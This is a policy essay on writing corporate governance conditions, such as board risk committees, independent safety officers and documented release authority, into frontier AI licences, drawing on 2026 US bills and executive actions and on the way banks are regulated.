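# Safety governance structures as conditions of a frontier AI licence

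## What a governance condition on a frontier AI licence is

A frontier AI licence would be a government permission to train or release the most capable general-purpose AI models. Policy writers call the companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, frontier developers. Legislators mostly define the group by how much computing power and money a company spends. As of December 2026, no country requires these companies to hold a general licence, though several proposals would. Some people who favour licensing want it to depend on the company's organisation as well as on its models. A governance condition is a licence term about that organisation, such as which directors oversee catastrophic risk, whom the safety staff report to, or who can stop a release.

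Airlines, banks and nuclear power stations already need licences. Licensing makes it unlawful to carry on an activity without permission, and the authority that grants permission can refuse it, attach conditions to it, or withdraw it if the holder breaks them. Registration is milder because a company only has to tell the government what it is doing. Liability lets people sue after harm has happened. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, traces support for licensing to the worry that some harms from advanced AI could be so severe that liability would come too late.

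A governance condition is a licence term that concerns the people at the company who read a model's test results and decide what to do about them. A regulator can also attach a test condition, which concerns the model itself and might require it to score below some threshold when experts try to get its help with a biological weapon.

A hypothetical company's licence requires only that, before each release, the model score below a set limit on tests of whether it can break into computer networks. The new model passes. Four days before launch, the engineer who heads release safety notices that the testers gave the model a short time limit, and that it gets much further with a longer one. She asks for two weeks to rerun the tests. Her manager, the head of product, has promised customers the launch date, and he points out, correctly, that the model has passed. She has nobody else to ask, and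 the release goes ahead.

The company has fully complied with its licence condition. A regulator who saw only the scores would find nothing wrong, perhaps until somebody used the model in an attack. If a second condition barred the company from releasing a covered model without the written approval of an officer who does not report, directly or indirectly, to anyone responsible for product revenue, the company would have been in breach before the model existed. An inspector could have found that breach by reading the organisation chart and talking to the engineer for ten minutes.

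The second condition does not guarantee any particular outcome. An independent officer might also have approved the model, and a reporting line does not show whether a model is dangerous. But a test result covers only one model on one date, whereas a reporting line affects every decision made while it is in place, including decisions about models that nobody outside the company knows about yet.

### The five arrangements

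Five arrangements come up most often in discussions of what a frontier AI licence should require, and the invented company had no working version of any of them.

A board risk committee is a group of directors who oversee risk, in this case catastrophic risk from AI models. Directors can overrule and dismiss a chief executive, so the committee is the last body inside a company that can uphold an objection. In the example, the engineer's request for two more weeks could have reached this committee.

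An accountable executive is the one named person who is responsible for safety and controls the money and staff it needs. Drafters should keep that control in the definition, because an executive without a budget would take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

An independent safety officer is a senior official who oversees safety, does not report to the product side, and is protected from dismissal for objecting. The officer usually also has an escalation right, which is the right to take an objection past their own managers to the board or the regulator. The officer checks the safety work that the accountable executive is responsible for, so one person cannot do both jobs well.

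Separating safety from product extends the same idea to whole teams. The people who design and run the tests have a head, a budget and a promotion path that do not depend on the product staff waiting for the results.

Documented decision authority is a written assignment of the power to start, stop or approve a training run, the internal use of a model, or a public release. It is probably the least burdensome of the five conditions, and the others depend on it. An inspector cannot tell whether the decision-maker was independent unless a document names them.

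### Why look inside the company at all

The case for governance conditions begins with the unreliability of tests. If tests were reliable, a regulator could decide from the scores, and governance conditions would add little. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, argues that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and escape detection, and that the risk of a released model can change as users find ways to enhance it. Half a year later, Smith judged the science of AI evaluation to be in its infancy and noted that even leading developers discover capabilities and safety problems after release. Test methods have advanced since then. But the testers in the invented case did not push the model hard enough, which is a problem of effort as much as of method, and someone has to decide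 how much effort is enough.

That decision falls to people under commercial pressure. Anderljung and colleagues want the assessed risk to determine whether and how a developer releases a model, with outcomes ranging from unrestricted release to no release. Most real cases will fall between the two, and somebody will have to judge whether the safeguards on the released model are adequate. A head of product can make that judgement honestly and still be biased towards releasing on schedule.

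Outsiders see very little of how a frontier company decides to release a model. The US government has had early access to some models for years through agreements between Anthropic, OpenAI and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), those agreements did not cover all frontier companies or provide for public transparency about the testing. Early access also does not let the government observe the meeting where the company decides to release the model. A governance condition puts people in that meeting who have both the relevant information and a duty to use it.

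Governance conditions are also easier to check, because an inspector who could not judge a cyber evaluation can still see whether a post is vacant or a signature is missing. Smith points out that machine-learning expertise is found mostly in industry and universities and is scarce in the federal government. However, a company can fake an organisation chart more easily than a capability.

The basic worry about governance conditions is compliance theatre, where a company has the required structure on paper but makes decisions as before. The committee might meet twice a year to hear a reassuring presentation, and the safety officer might sign every release because the job became unpleasant for the last one who refused. This could leave the public worse off than having no condition, if a regulator who sees the required structure examines the model less closely.

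A board can have real formal power and still fail to make its decisions hold. Smith's article opens with November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days he was back and five of the six board seats had changed hands. Smith takes the episode as evidence of the limits of self-regulation. It is more troubling for anyone drafting a governance condition, because the board had exactly the authority that a licence might require and used it, yet its decision was reversed. However, no regulator stood behind the board. A licence would have given the directors an outside body to appeal to, though it is unclear whether that would have changed the result.

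A developer can game a governance condition, but it can also game a testing condition by tuning its model to a known test. The two kinds of condition fail in different ways, which is a fair reason to want both.

### How the licensing idea developed

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed licensing as one of several options for regulating frontier AI. They wanted bodies to set safety standards, registration and reporting to show regulators what developers were doing, and a way to make developers comply. They thought voluntary certification might help with compliance but would probably not be enough without government. Their two remedies were a supervisory authority with the power to punish developers and a licence requirement for deploying frontier models and potentially for developing them. The four minimum standards they proposed all concern models: risk assessment, scrutiny by outside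 experts, release rules tied to the assessed risk, and monitoring after release. Their proposals for informing regulators do reach inside the company in one respect, since they include whistleblower protection.

In the same year two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework that called for a licensing regime for advanced models. Smith cites it as a sign that the idea had reached Congress. He divides the making of a model into three stages (assembling the hardware, training, and deployment), each of which could need its own licence. For example, Microsoft would need one for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A single licence at the start, with continuing duties, would also be possible.

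A licence that a company holds continuously, from before training, has much more room for terms about the company than a licence that covers one release of one model. Smith lists terms on information security, evaluation during and after training, and monitoring of released models. The closest he comes to internal organisation is a programme against insider threats. He does not ask for a committee, a safety officer or a reporting line.

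The Senate framework of April 2024, listed in the AGORA policy archive as the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), is narrower still. It would cover future models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations that are either broadly capable or meant for work in fields such as bioengineering and cybersecurity. Developers would notify an oversight body before training and obtain a licence before release. Licences would come in tiers, so that a low-risk model could be released as open source and a riskier one only to vetted customers. The evaluation would cover only whether the model had enough safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. In the invented case, an official who learned that the head of release safety answered to the head of product would therefore have no ground for refusing the licence.

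ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of human extinction from AI, proposes much broader licensing. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, its brief for American legislators, sets the threshold for a training licence at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Senate figure. Large data centres would need a compute licence, and developers who build products on a licensed model would need an application licence. The regulator could also ban some capabilities, such as AI systems that improve other AI systems. Applicants for the training licence would have to present detailed plans for managing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that poses unacceptable risk. A shutdown procedure would normally name who gives the order, so this comes close to requiring documented decision authority, but the brief goes no further. It describes the regulator's own organisation in detail, including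 staggered terms for the commissioners and a separate board of experts with power to order shutdowns, but asks for nothing comparable in the companies.

The best-known licensing proposals are mainly about tests, safeguards and security. The idea of writing the five arrangements into a licence comes more from aviation, banking and nuclear power.

### The US government's interventions in 2026

While the formal proposals were pending in Congress, the executive branch began to intervene in releases. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and on 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30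 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted, using classified tests of cyber ability. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Kahn (2026), in Fortune, reported that the bar also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, and that Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone. Commerce dropped the requirement on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5*.

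In between, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request before a launch. Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026) reported that Altman told his staff the government would approve access customer by customer. OpenAI complied, and government experts tested the model further. In early July a source told Axios that the company had a green light for general release. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rested entirely with the companies.

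Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), concedes that no single step amounted to licensing but argues that the steps together did, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attacked the June action as the worst version of a licensing regime, arbitrary and after the fact. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress and takes no side, reads the order itself as stopping short of formal licensing.

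The Anthropic case is very close to a licence in the ordinary sense of permission with conditions attached, because Anthropic faced a legal bar that Commerce lifted in return for commitments. OpenAI received a request and agreed to it, so nobody found out what would have happened if it had refused. Neither case looks much like the regime that the licensing proposals describe, because the terms were not public. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but had still not released the text by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The details that became public concerned security and lists of customers. No report has described a demand about who inside Anthropic or OpenAI may approve a release.

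A governance condition with legal force would need a firmer legal basis. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully impose a permit system without an existing statute to rely on or a new one from Congress. A Senate draft would supply part of that basis. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws. Those state laws so far require developers to publish and report, but not to seek permission. In the House, no AI bill had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). For now, the closest things to governance conditions on a frontier developer are the terms that the attorneys general of California and Delaware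 secured when OpenAI restructured in 2025.

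## Deciding how much internal structure to prescribe

The drafter of a governance condition must first decide how much of the company's organisation to specify. The condition can name a structure, such as a committee of independent directors. It can require a process, such as assigning responsibility for catastrophic risk and documenting the assignment, and let the company choose who takes it on. Or it can require only a result, for example that the company adequately mitigate the risk, and let the company organise itself. These forms lie on a scale from most to least prescriptive, and many real texts mix them.

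### One condition written three ways

In the invented company whose engineer wanted two more weeks of testing, everyone who could stop a release had a stake in the launch date. A drafter could try to fix this with a structure clause: "The licensee shall not release a covered model without the written approval of a committee of at least three directors, none of whom is its employee." A process clause might read: "The licensee shall give a named person authority to refuse the release of a covered model, record this in writing, and ensure that the person is suitably independent." A result clause might read: "The licensee shall not release a covered model unless it has adequately mitigated the catastrophic risk."

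Under the result clause, the release would probably still have gone ahead, because the head of product could have cited the passing scores as proof that the company had mitigated the risk. The regulator could have called the testing inadequate, but probably only after an attack.

The process clause helps more, though a lot depends on the word "suitably". The company could name the head of product's deputy and defend the choice for months. If it named a senior person from outside the product side, the engineer would have someone to take a concern to.

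The company has no such committee, so the structure clause puts it in breach from the first day. But the clause doesn't guarantee the engineer a hearing. The head of product could show the passing scores to three directors who have never met the engineer, and they might approve the release in ten minutes. Prescription tends to grow as drafters try to close gaps like this one. Here the drafter would want a further clause on who may address the committee, and probably another on how early the members receive the papers.

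### The theory of management-based regulation

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's influential *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) divides a company's work into planning, acting and output, and a government can intervene at any of these stages. A technology-based rule controls the acting, by requiring a particular machine or method. A performance-based rule controls the output, for example by capping emissions. A management-based rule controls the planning, by requiring the company to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and, usually, keep records to show that it followed the plan. American meat plants have worked under a management-based rule since the late 1990s. Each plant identifies the steps where contamination could get in, sets a limit for each step, such as a cooking temperature, and monitors it.

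Coglianese and Lazer's advice depends on how easily the regulator can measure the output and how similar the companies are. If measurement is easy, a performance rule lets each company find its own cheapest way to comply. If measurement is hard but the companies are alike, the regulator can require them all to use one proven technology. If measurement is hard and the companies differ, management-based regulation is suitable because its planning requirements draw on what each company knows about itself, whereas a regulator who requires a technology has to know of one that works in every plant.

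A licence condition that requires a particular committee works much like a rule that requires a particular machine, because in both cases the government chooses the means. It is still management-based in one sense, since every governance condition concerns management.

Frontier AI clearly meets the condition about measurement. The output that matters is the absence of a catastrophe, which a regulator cannot measure directly, and the tests used instead are unreliable.

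The condition about differences is harder to judge. Frontier developers train similar models on similar chips, but their corporate forms vary widely. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's business. A separate trust helps choose Anthropic's directors. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose directors also oversee search, advertising and cloud computing. A clause requiring "a committee of directors" would therefore mean something different at each company. At Alphabet, the committee could sit several layers of management above the people who test the models.

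The theory favours a process clause on both counts, but Coglianese and Lazer conclude that management-based regulation entangles government and companies far more than other kinds do, because regulators have to intervene at several stages and nobody is sure what good management is. Frontier AI developers also have less incentive to follow their plans than a meat plant does. A meat plant that poisons its customers loses them, whereas a frontier developer keeps the revenue from an early launch and would share the harm from a catastrophe with everyone else. It may plan carefully and then not follow the plan when it matters, so a process clause needs a regulator to check that the company does what it planned.

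### Starting with principles and moving to rules

Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues (2024) applied similar reasoning to frontier AI in *From Principles to Rules*. A principle might require AI systems to be safe, while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities under a specified protocol. Rules give companies certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator who does not yet know which behaviour would achieve the aim. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles, closely supervising how developers follow them, and urgently building up the regulator's capacity. They think regulation should probably become more rule-based over time.

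Schuett and colleagues' recommendation assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. Those assumptions fit capability tests well but company organisation less well, since banks, airlines and nuclear operators have run risk committees and independent safety posts for decades, and their regulators have watched some of these fail. A drafter could accept the argument for tests and still start with more specific rules on reporting lines. Schuett and colleagues allow for this because they think the right level of detail can differ between requirements.

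This advice also depends on close supervision. No US federal body yet has the power to supervise how frontier developers organise themselves. Without supervision, developers decide for themselves what a principle requires.

### Where the laws, codes and bills fall

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier developers. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report, groups them as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a published document describing how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure staff carry the framework out. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's model closely.

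California's governance provision names no committee, officer or reporting line. The invented company could satisfy it by publishing a framework under which the head of product approves every release. But a developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so it effectively writes its own governance condition and can be in breach of it. Illinois adds outside scrutiny through SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

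The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more detailed. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to define who is responsible for systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. They define who oversees the risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the management works. They also commit to give those people adequate resources.

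So far this is a process clause, but the Code also describes a structure that counts as compliance. Broadly, a signatory is presumed to comply if a committee of its supervisory board, or another suitable independent body, oversees the risk, the executives who run research or product are responsible for managing it, and at least one executive with no responsibility for those businesses monitors it. A company may organise itself differently, but must then show that its arrangement is adequate. Smaller companies may give the oversight role to a single board member.

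The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, combines several forms. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July after working on it with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework would have to cover "internal governance practices to ensure implementation", which is nearly the Californian wording.

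Each year an outside auditor would also assess the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for the framework. Because the assessment covers empowerment, the auditor would have to report on what those officials could actually do, as well as whether the developer had named them.

For the largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, the bill adds a test of results. A verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, would judge whether "governance policies and practices" are adequate for "achieving acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines those levels as enough mitigation for the model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a weak standard for a governance condition, because a developer that expects its model to cure diseases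 could set very large benefits against very large risks, and nobody can measure either with much confidence.

The July text would also give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. Those requirements would have to address every listed item, including governance. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) calls this rulemaking authority "narrow", so it is unclear whether an official could use it to require a board committee. Trahan has since produced a revised version, which contains no binding federal safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

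The July text would bar a large developer from building or operating a frontier model unless it files a federal disclosure statement listing its addresses, its major owners and three points of contact. The statement need not name the person in charge of safety, but that requirement would be easy to add.

Other bills focus more on the model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which makes it a full licensing regime. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside the companies, set safety standards for models and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

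SAFE would affect how developers organise their research. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". This would be a process requirement, and the government would set how strict it is. The text may still change, since Beyer invited further comment from experts when the sponsors published their outline (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

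The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of AI systems to "maintain the technical capability to throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). A company could meet a technical requirement like this without deciding who may use the switch.

The Senate leadership's talks came closest to prescribing only a result. Companies would have had to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, as Stan reported. Negotiators also debated letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Such a duty would probably make company structure relevant again as evidence, since a developer asked for proof would produce its committee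 minutes and sign-off records. The talks had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

Two proposals from outside government would have each developer name a single responsible officer. Under *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), each developer "must name an officer responsible for the framework's maintenance and implementation". Anthropic's 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would have developers "identify a primarily responsible corporate officer", describe how employees can raise concerns without retaliation, and confirm before each deployment that they have implemented their framework.

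Neither proposal gives the officer a budget, independence from the product side or the power to refuse a release, so the invented company could comply by naming its head of product. ARI partly makes up for this by proposing a standing team of government examiners at each developer, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Anthropic has since circulated a federal bill of its own. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that after the bill leaked in October, safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it.

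| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Form of the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Process, chosen and published by the developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Process, chosen and published by the developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Published framework with outside audit |
| EU Code of Practice | Published in July 2025; voluntary | Process, with a model structure that counts as compliance |
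| FRONTIER Act | In House committees since July; revised version out | Process, audit of senior staff's power, and a result test |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Results against government standards, some process |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate in December | Government approval before release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House in July | Technical capability only |
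| Senate duty of care | Talks had stalled by late September | Result |
| ARI blueprint | Proposal | One named officer, federal standards and examiners |
| Anthropic framework | Proposal from 2025 | One named officer and published processes |

### Arguments over naming the structure

The main argument for prescribing structures is that they are easier to enforce, since an inspector can check that a named structure exists without having to judge the model. A company with no committee cannot claim to meet a clause that requires one. A company can still fill the committee with friendly directors, but it has to do so openly, and the regulator can then tighten the definition.

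Good lawyers make the process clause easier to satisfy. Almost any company can show that it has assigned responsibility to someone, and each side can produce an expert report on what counts as "suitably independent". The result clause is even weaker as a tool for prevention, because the developer first assesses what counts as adequate and knows far more about the model than the official who questions that assessment. ARI sees a similar fault in the state laws, which do not guarantee that a published framework is any good.

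I think the strongest drafting argument against prescribing internal structure is that naming a structure in the licence can lock in one view of where the dangerous decisions happen.

The sample structure clause covers only release. ARI cites evidence that models can reach dangerous capability thresholds while only the developer's staff are using them, so its blueprint counts internal use as deployment. A company under the sample clause could run such a model internally for months without consulting the committee. The clause would need an amendment to cover internal use, which a process clause assigning responsibility for catastrophic risk in general would already cover.

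Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises FRONTIER on similar grounds because, in its view, the bill avoids "baking detailed technical standards into law" and has licensed organisations judge whether each developer's framework is adequate. The argument is persuasive for technical standards. It is weaker for a rule that the person approving a release must not answer to the head of sales, because new models are unlikely to make that rule obsolete.

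Opponents also object that mandated structures suit large firms. Alphabet already has three outside directors, but a young company run by its founders would have to recruit them. How much this matters depends on the threshold for needing a licence. If the only threshold is computing power, the clause could apply to a small company, but a company that meets a high spending threshold can find three directors. ARI would cover only developers that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, and FRONTIER's framework duties start at $1 billion of AI spending over three years.

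Compliance theatre is a serious risk under the structure clause, but it can also occur under the process and result clauses. A licensee can respond to a process clause with a binder of assignments that nobody reads, and to a result clause with a long report in which it argues that the risk is acceptable. A committee that exists only for show may be easier to detect, because an inspector can interview its members separately about the last release they discussed.

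### Combining the forms in a licence

A regulator with a handful of licensees can write conditions for each, naming the committee at one company and an officer at another, and can change them when the company changes. The attorneys general who dealt with OpenAI in 2025, for example, were negotiating with a single company. Much of the argument against prescription doesn't apply to such tailored conditions, because it assumes one rule for every company. But with tailoring, the company helps to write its own terms, rivals may get easier ones, and the public may never see them, as happened with the security commitments Anthropic made to the Commerce Department in June.

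A reasonable compromise is to prescribe only the features that every company should have, and to offer a model structure for companies that want certainty about compliance. The sample condition might then read: "The licensee shall give a named person or body authority to refuse the release or internal use of a covered model. That person or body shall not report to anyone responsible for product revenue. A committee of at least three directors who are not employees satisfies this condition unless the regulator notifies the licensee otherwise."

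The invented company would fail to meet the requirement in the second sentence, however "suitably" is interpreted. Alphabet could give the power to an officer close to Google DeepMind's work, and a smaller developer could do the same without recruiting directors.

The last sentence is the riskiest, because lawyers will steer companies towards the arrangement that the text treats as sufficient, whether or not it works in their company. The words "unless the regulator notifies the licensee otherwise" guard against this only if the regulator has staff who can recognise a committee that approves everything and are willing to send the notice. A regulator without such staff would do better to drop the presumption and make each company justify its own arrangement.

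## Requiring a board risk committee with safety expertise

Any three directors who are not employees would satisfy the sample condition at the end of the previous section, even if none of them understood model evaluations or was ever shown one. If the committee is to catch the kind of mistake that the invented company's engineer caught, the condition must also cover what its members know, what information they receive and what they can stop.

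### The Federal Reserve's rule for large banks

American bank regulators already impose most of such a requirement for financial risk. The Federal Reserve's Regulation YY, *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies*, requires the parent company of any banking group with at least $100 billion in assets to have a risk committee that approves the group's risk-management policies and oversees how managers carry them out. The committee works under a written charter, has no other function and reports directly to the full board. It must meet at least quarterly and keep full records, including of its decisions.

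At least one committee member must have "experience in identifying, assessing, and managing risk exposures of large, complex financial firms". The chair cannot have worked for the company in the previous three years, cannot be a close relative of anyone who was an executive officer during that time, and must meet the securities regulator's or stock exchange's definition of an independent director. A chief risk officer reports to both the committee and the chief executive.

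An inspector can check nearly all of this from a charter, a calendar and a few CVs. The Fed also separately requires a committee at groups with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk Committee Requirement for Bank Holding Companies* (2023), so it evidently does not think only the largest groups can afford one.

Copying Regulation YY's risk committee rule into an AI licence would also copy its gaps. The rule sets no minimum size or quorum for the committee, and its detailed independence test applies only to the chair. The committee approves policies but not individual products. Bank regulators can tolerate these gaps because banks must also hold capital, which absorbs losses when the committee misjudges a risk. A frontier developer has no comparable protection against a catastrophe.

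### Which company's board

A committee at Google DeepMind would be closer to the tests than one made up of Alphabet's directors, but it would have no authority over Alphabet, which controls the budget and can overrule Google DeepMind's managers. Regulation YY puts a bank's risk committee at the parent company and makes it responsible for operations worldwide. If a foreign bank controls the American group, the requirement applies to the company through which the foreign bank holds its US business.

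A licence could identify the right board by its powers: "The committee shall be a committee of the board of the company that sets the licensee's budget and can overrule its release decisions." For Google DeepMind, that would be Alphabet's board. A British regulator would find this clause harder to use, because Google DeepMind is based in London but Alphabet's directors are in California. The regulator could instead follow the Fed's approach to foreign banks and require a committee at the local company. This would be weaker, since the local managers would still depend on the parent for their jobs.

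Regulation YY's requirement that the risk committee do nothing but oversee risk is worth keeping. Under a looser clause, a parent company could comply by assigning AI risk to its existing audit committee, even if that committee gave it little time alongside tax and privacy.

### Size and independence

There is little evidence on how large the committee should be. ACCA, the accountants' professional body, reports that boards with fewer than eight directors take less financial risk. The same study found no significant effect from having a risk committee, so it gives limited support for requiring one. Five members is a reasonable choice because it leaves room for two experts and allows for an absence.

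The independence test should apply to every committee member. Stock exchange rules on how many independent directors a board needs are not a safe substitute, because some companies are exempt from them. Anthropic said in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, a status that exempts companies from several of these requirements.

The bank rule's test, which is based on employment and family, can miss a candidate's commercial dealings with the licensee. In October 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees who are not directors but elect a majority of the company's board, appointed the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs as a trustee. As an adviser on AI to Harvard's arts and sciences faculty, he had helped to secure the faculty's access to Anthropic's Claude models, according to The Harvard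 Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). Nothing suggests that the deal influenced his appointment, but the bank rule's test would not bring it to the regulator's attention. A sensible clause would bar anyone who currently buys from the licensee on an organisation's behalf, and require candidates to disclose earlier dealings.

The other appointment went in the opposite direction, from trustee to executive. In August Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*). Regulation YY's three-year rule applies to people who leave the company and later chair the committee, but not to committee members who later join the company. A member who hopes for a senior job has a reason not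 to annoy the people who could offer it. The licence could provide that "a member shall not accept employment or consultancy from the licensee within two years of leaving the committee."

Companies often pay outside directors partly in shares, which could give committee members a financial stake in the launch they are judging. Anthropic's trustees hold no equity, according to Anthropic (2026), and the licence condition could likewise require that committee members be paid in cash. It should also exclude anyone nominated by an investor that sells chips or cloud capacity to the developer.

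### Defining expertise so that an inspector can check it

If the drafter replaced "large, complex financial firms" with "frontier AI models" in the Fed's wording, almost any former AI executive would qualify. Requiring a doctorate in computer science would be easy to check, but it would admit people with no safety experience, such as someone who had spent twenty years working on advertising. Requiring a "deep understanding of AI risk" would be closer to what the regulator wants, but impossible to verify.

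It helps to separate two kinds of knowledge. Someone with technical expertise could read the invented company's test report and notice that the time limit was too short. Someone with safety expertise, perhaps from aviation or medicines, would ask who chose the time limit and whether the launch date came first. A definition based on what people have done could cover both:

"An expert member is a person who, for at least three of the past eight years, (a) designed or led tests of dangerous capabilities or safeguards in AI models, or research on controlling such models; or (b) held authority to refuse or stop the use of a medicine, aircraft or hazardous plant on safety grounds. The committee must have at least two expert members, at least one of whom qualifies under (a)."

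The regulator, not the company, should judge whether a candidate for the committee has the required safety expertise. An inspector can read reports the candidate has signed and telephone a former employer. In the United States, a company's board decides whether a member of its audit committee counts as a financial expert, whereas British regulators must approve the chair of a large bank's risk committee before the appointment takes effect. The British approach suits a regulator with only a handful of licensees.

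### Expert directors before the 2008 crisis

Expertise does not make a board cautious. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American bank holding companies with more financial expertise among their independent directors took more risk in the run-up to the financial crisis, by both balance-sheet and market measures. These banks performed slightly better before the crisis and much worse during it. An earlier version, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), found that the damage during the crisis was greater at larger banks. *Financial Experts on the Board* (Apergis, 2019) also linked expert directors to higher risk at British banks, especially large ones, but there the experts were associated with better performance.

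These are correlations, and a bank that already meant to take more risk might have recruited directors who understood complicated products. Minton and colleagues read their results as consistent with expert directors supporting the extra risk, which is plausible because the risk was profitable while prices rose. The directors may have understood the risk and used their knowledge to help the bank earn more.

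The obvious recruit for an AI committee is a former research chief from another developer, who could understand any evaluation but may have spent years getting models released. The bank evidence is a reason not to fill both expert seats with such people, but it does not justify preferring directors without expertise. Financial expertise in these studies is closer to general machine-learning skill than to experience of controlling risk, so the results are weaker evidence against recruiting people who have tested models for danger. A ban on all former developer staff would exclude many of the best testers. The licence could instead require that at least one expert has never held a research or commercial post at a frontier developer, and that neither expert owns shares in one.

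### Who oversees safety at the developers now

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. OpenAI, which has a Safety and Security Committee, and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90% for oversight by a board risk committee. Anthropic scored 25%, because its board received safety reports and approved policy changes but had no dedicated committee. The other nine, including Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft, scored 10% or less. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils, and version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function".

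Stelling and colleagues found that the gap between the median company and the best published practice was widest in risk governance, though they stress that a company may do more than it publishes. They suggest the problem is adoption, since banks and nuclear operators worked out the methods long ago.

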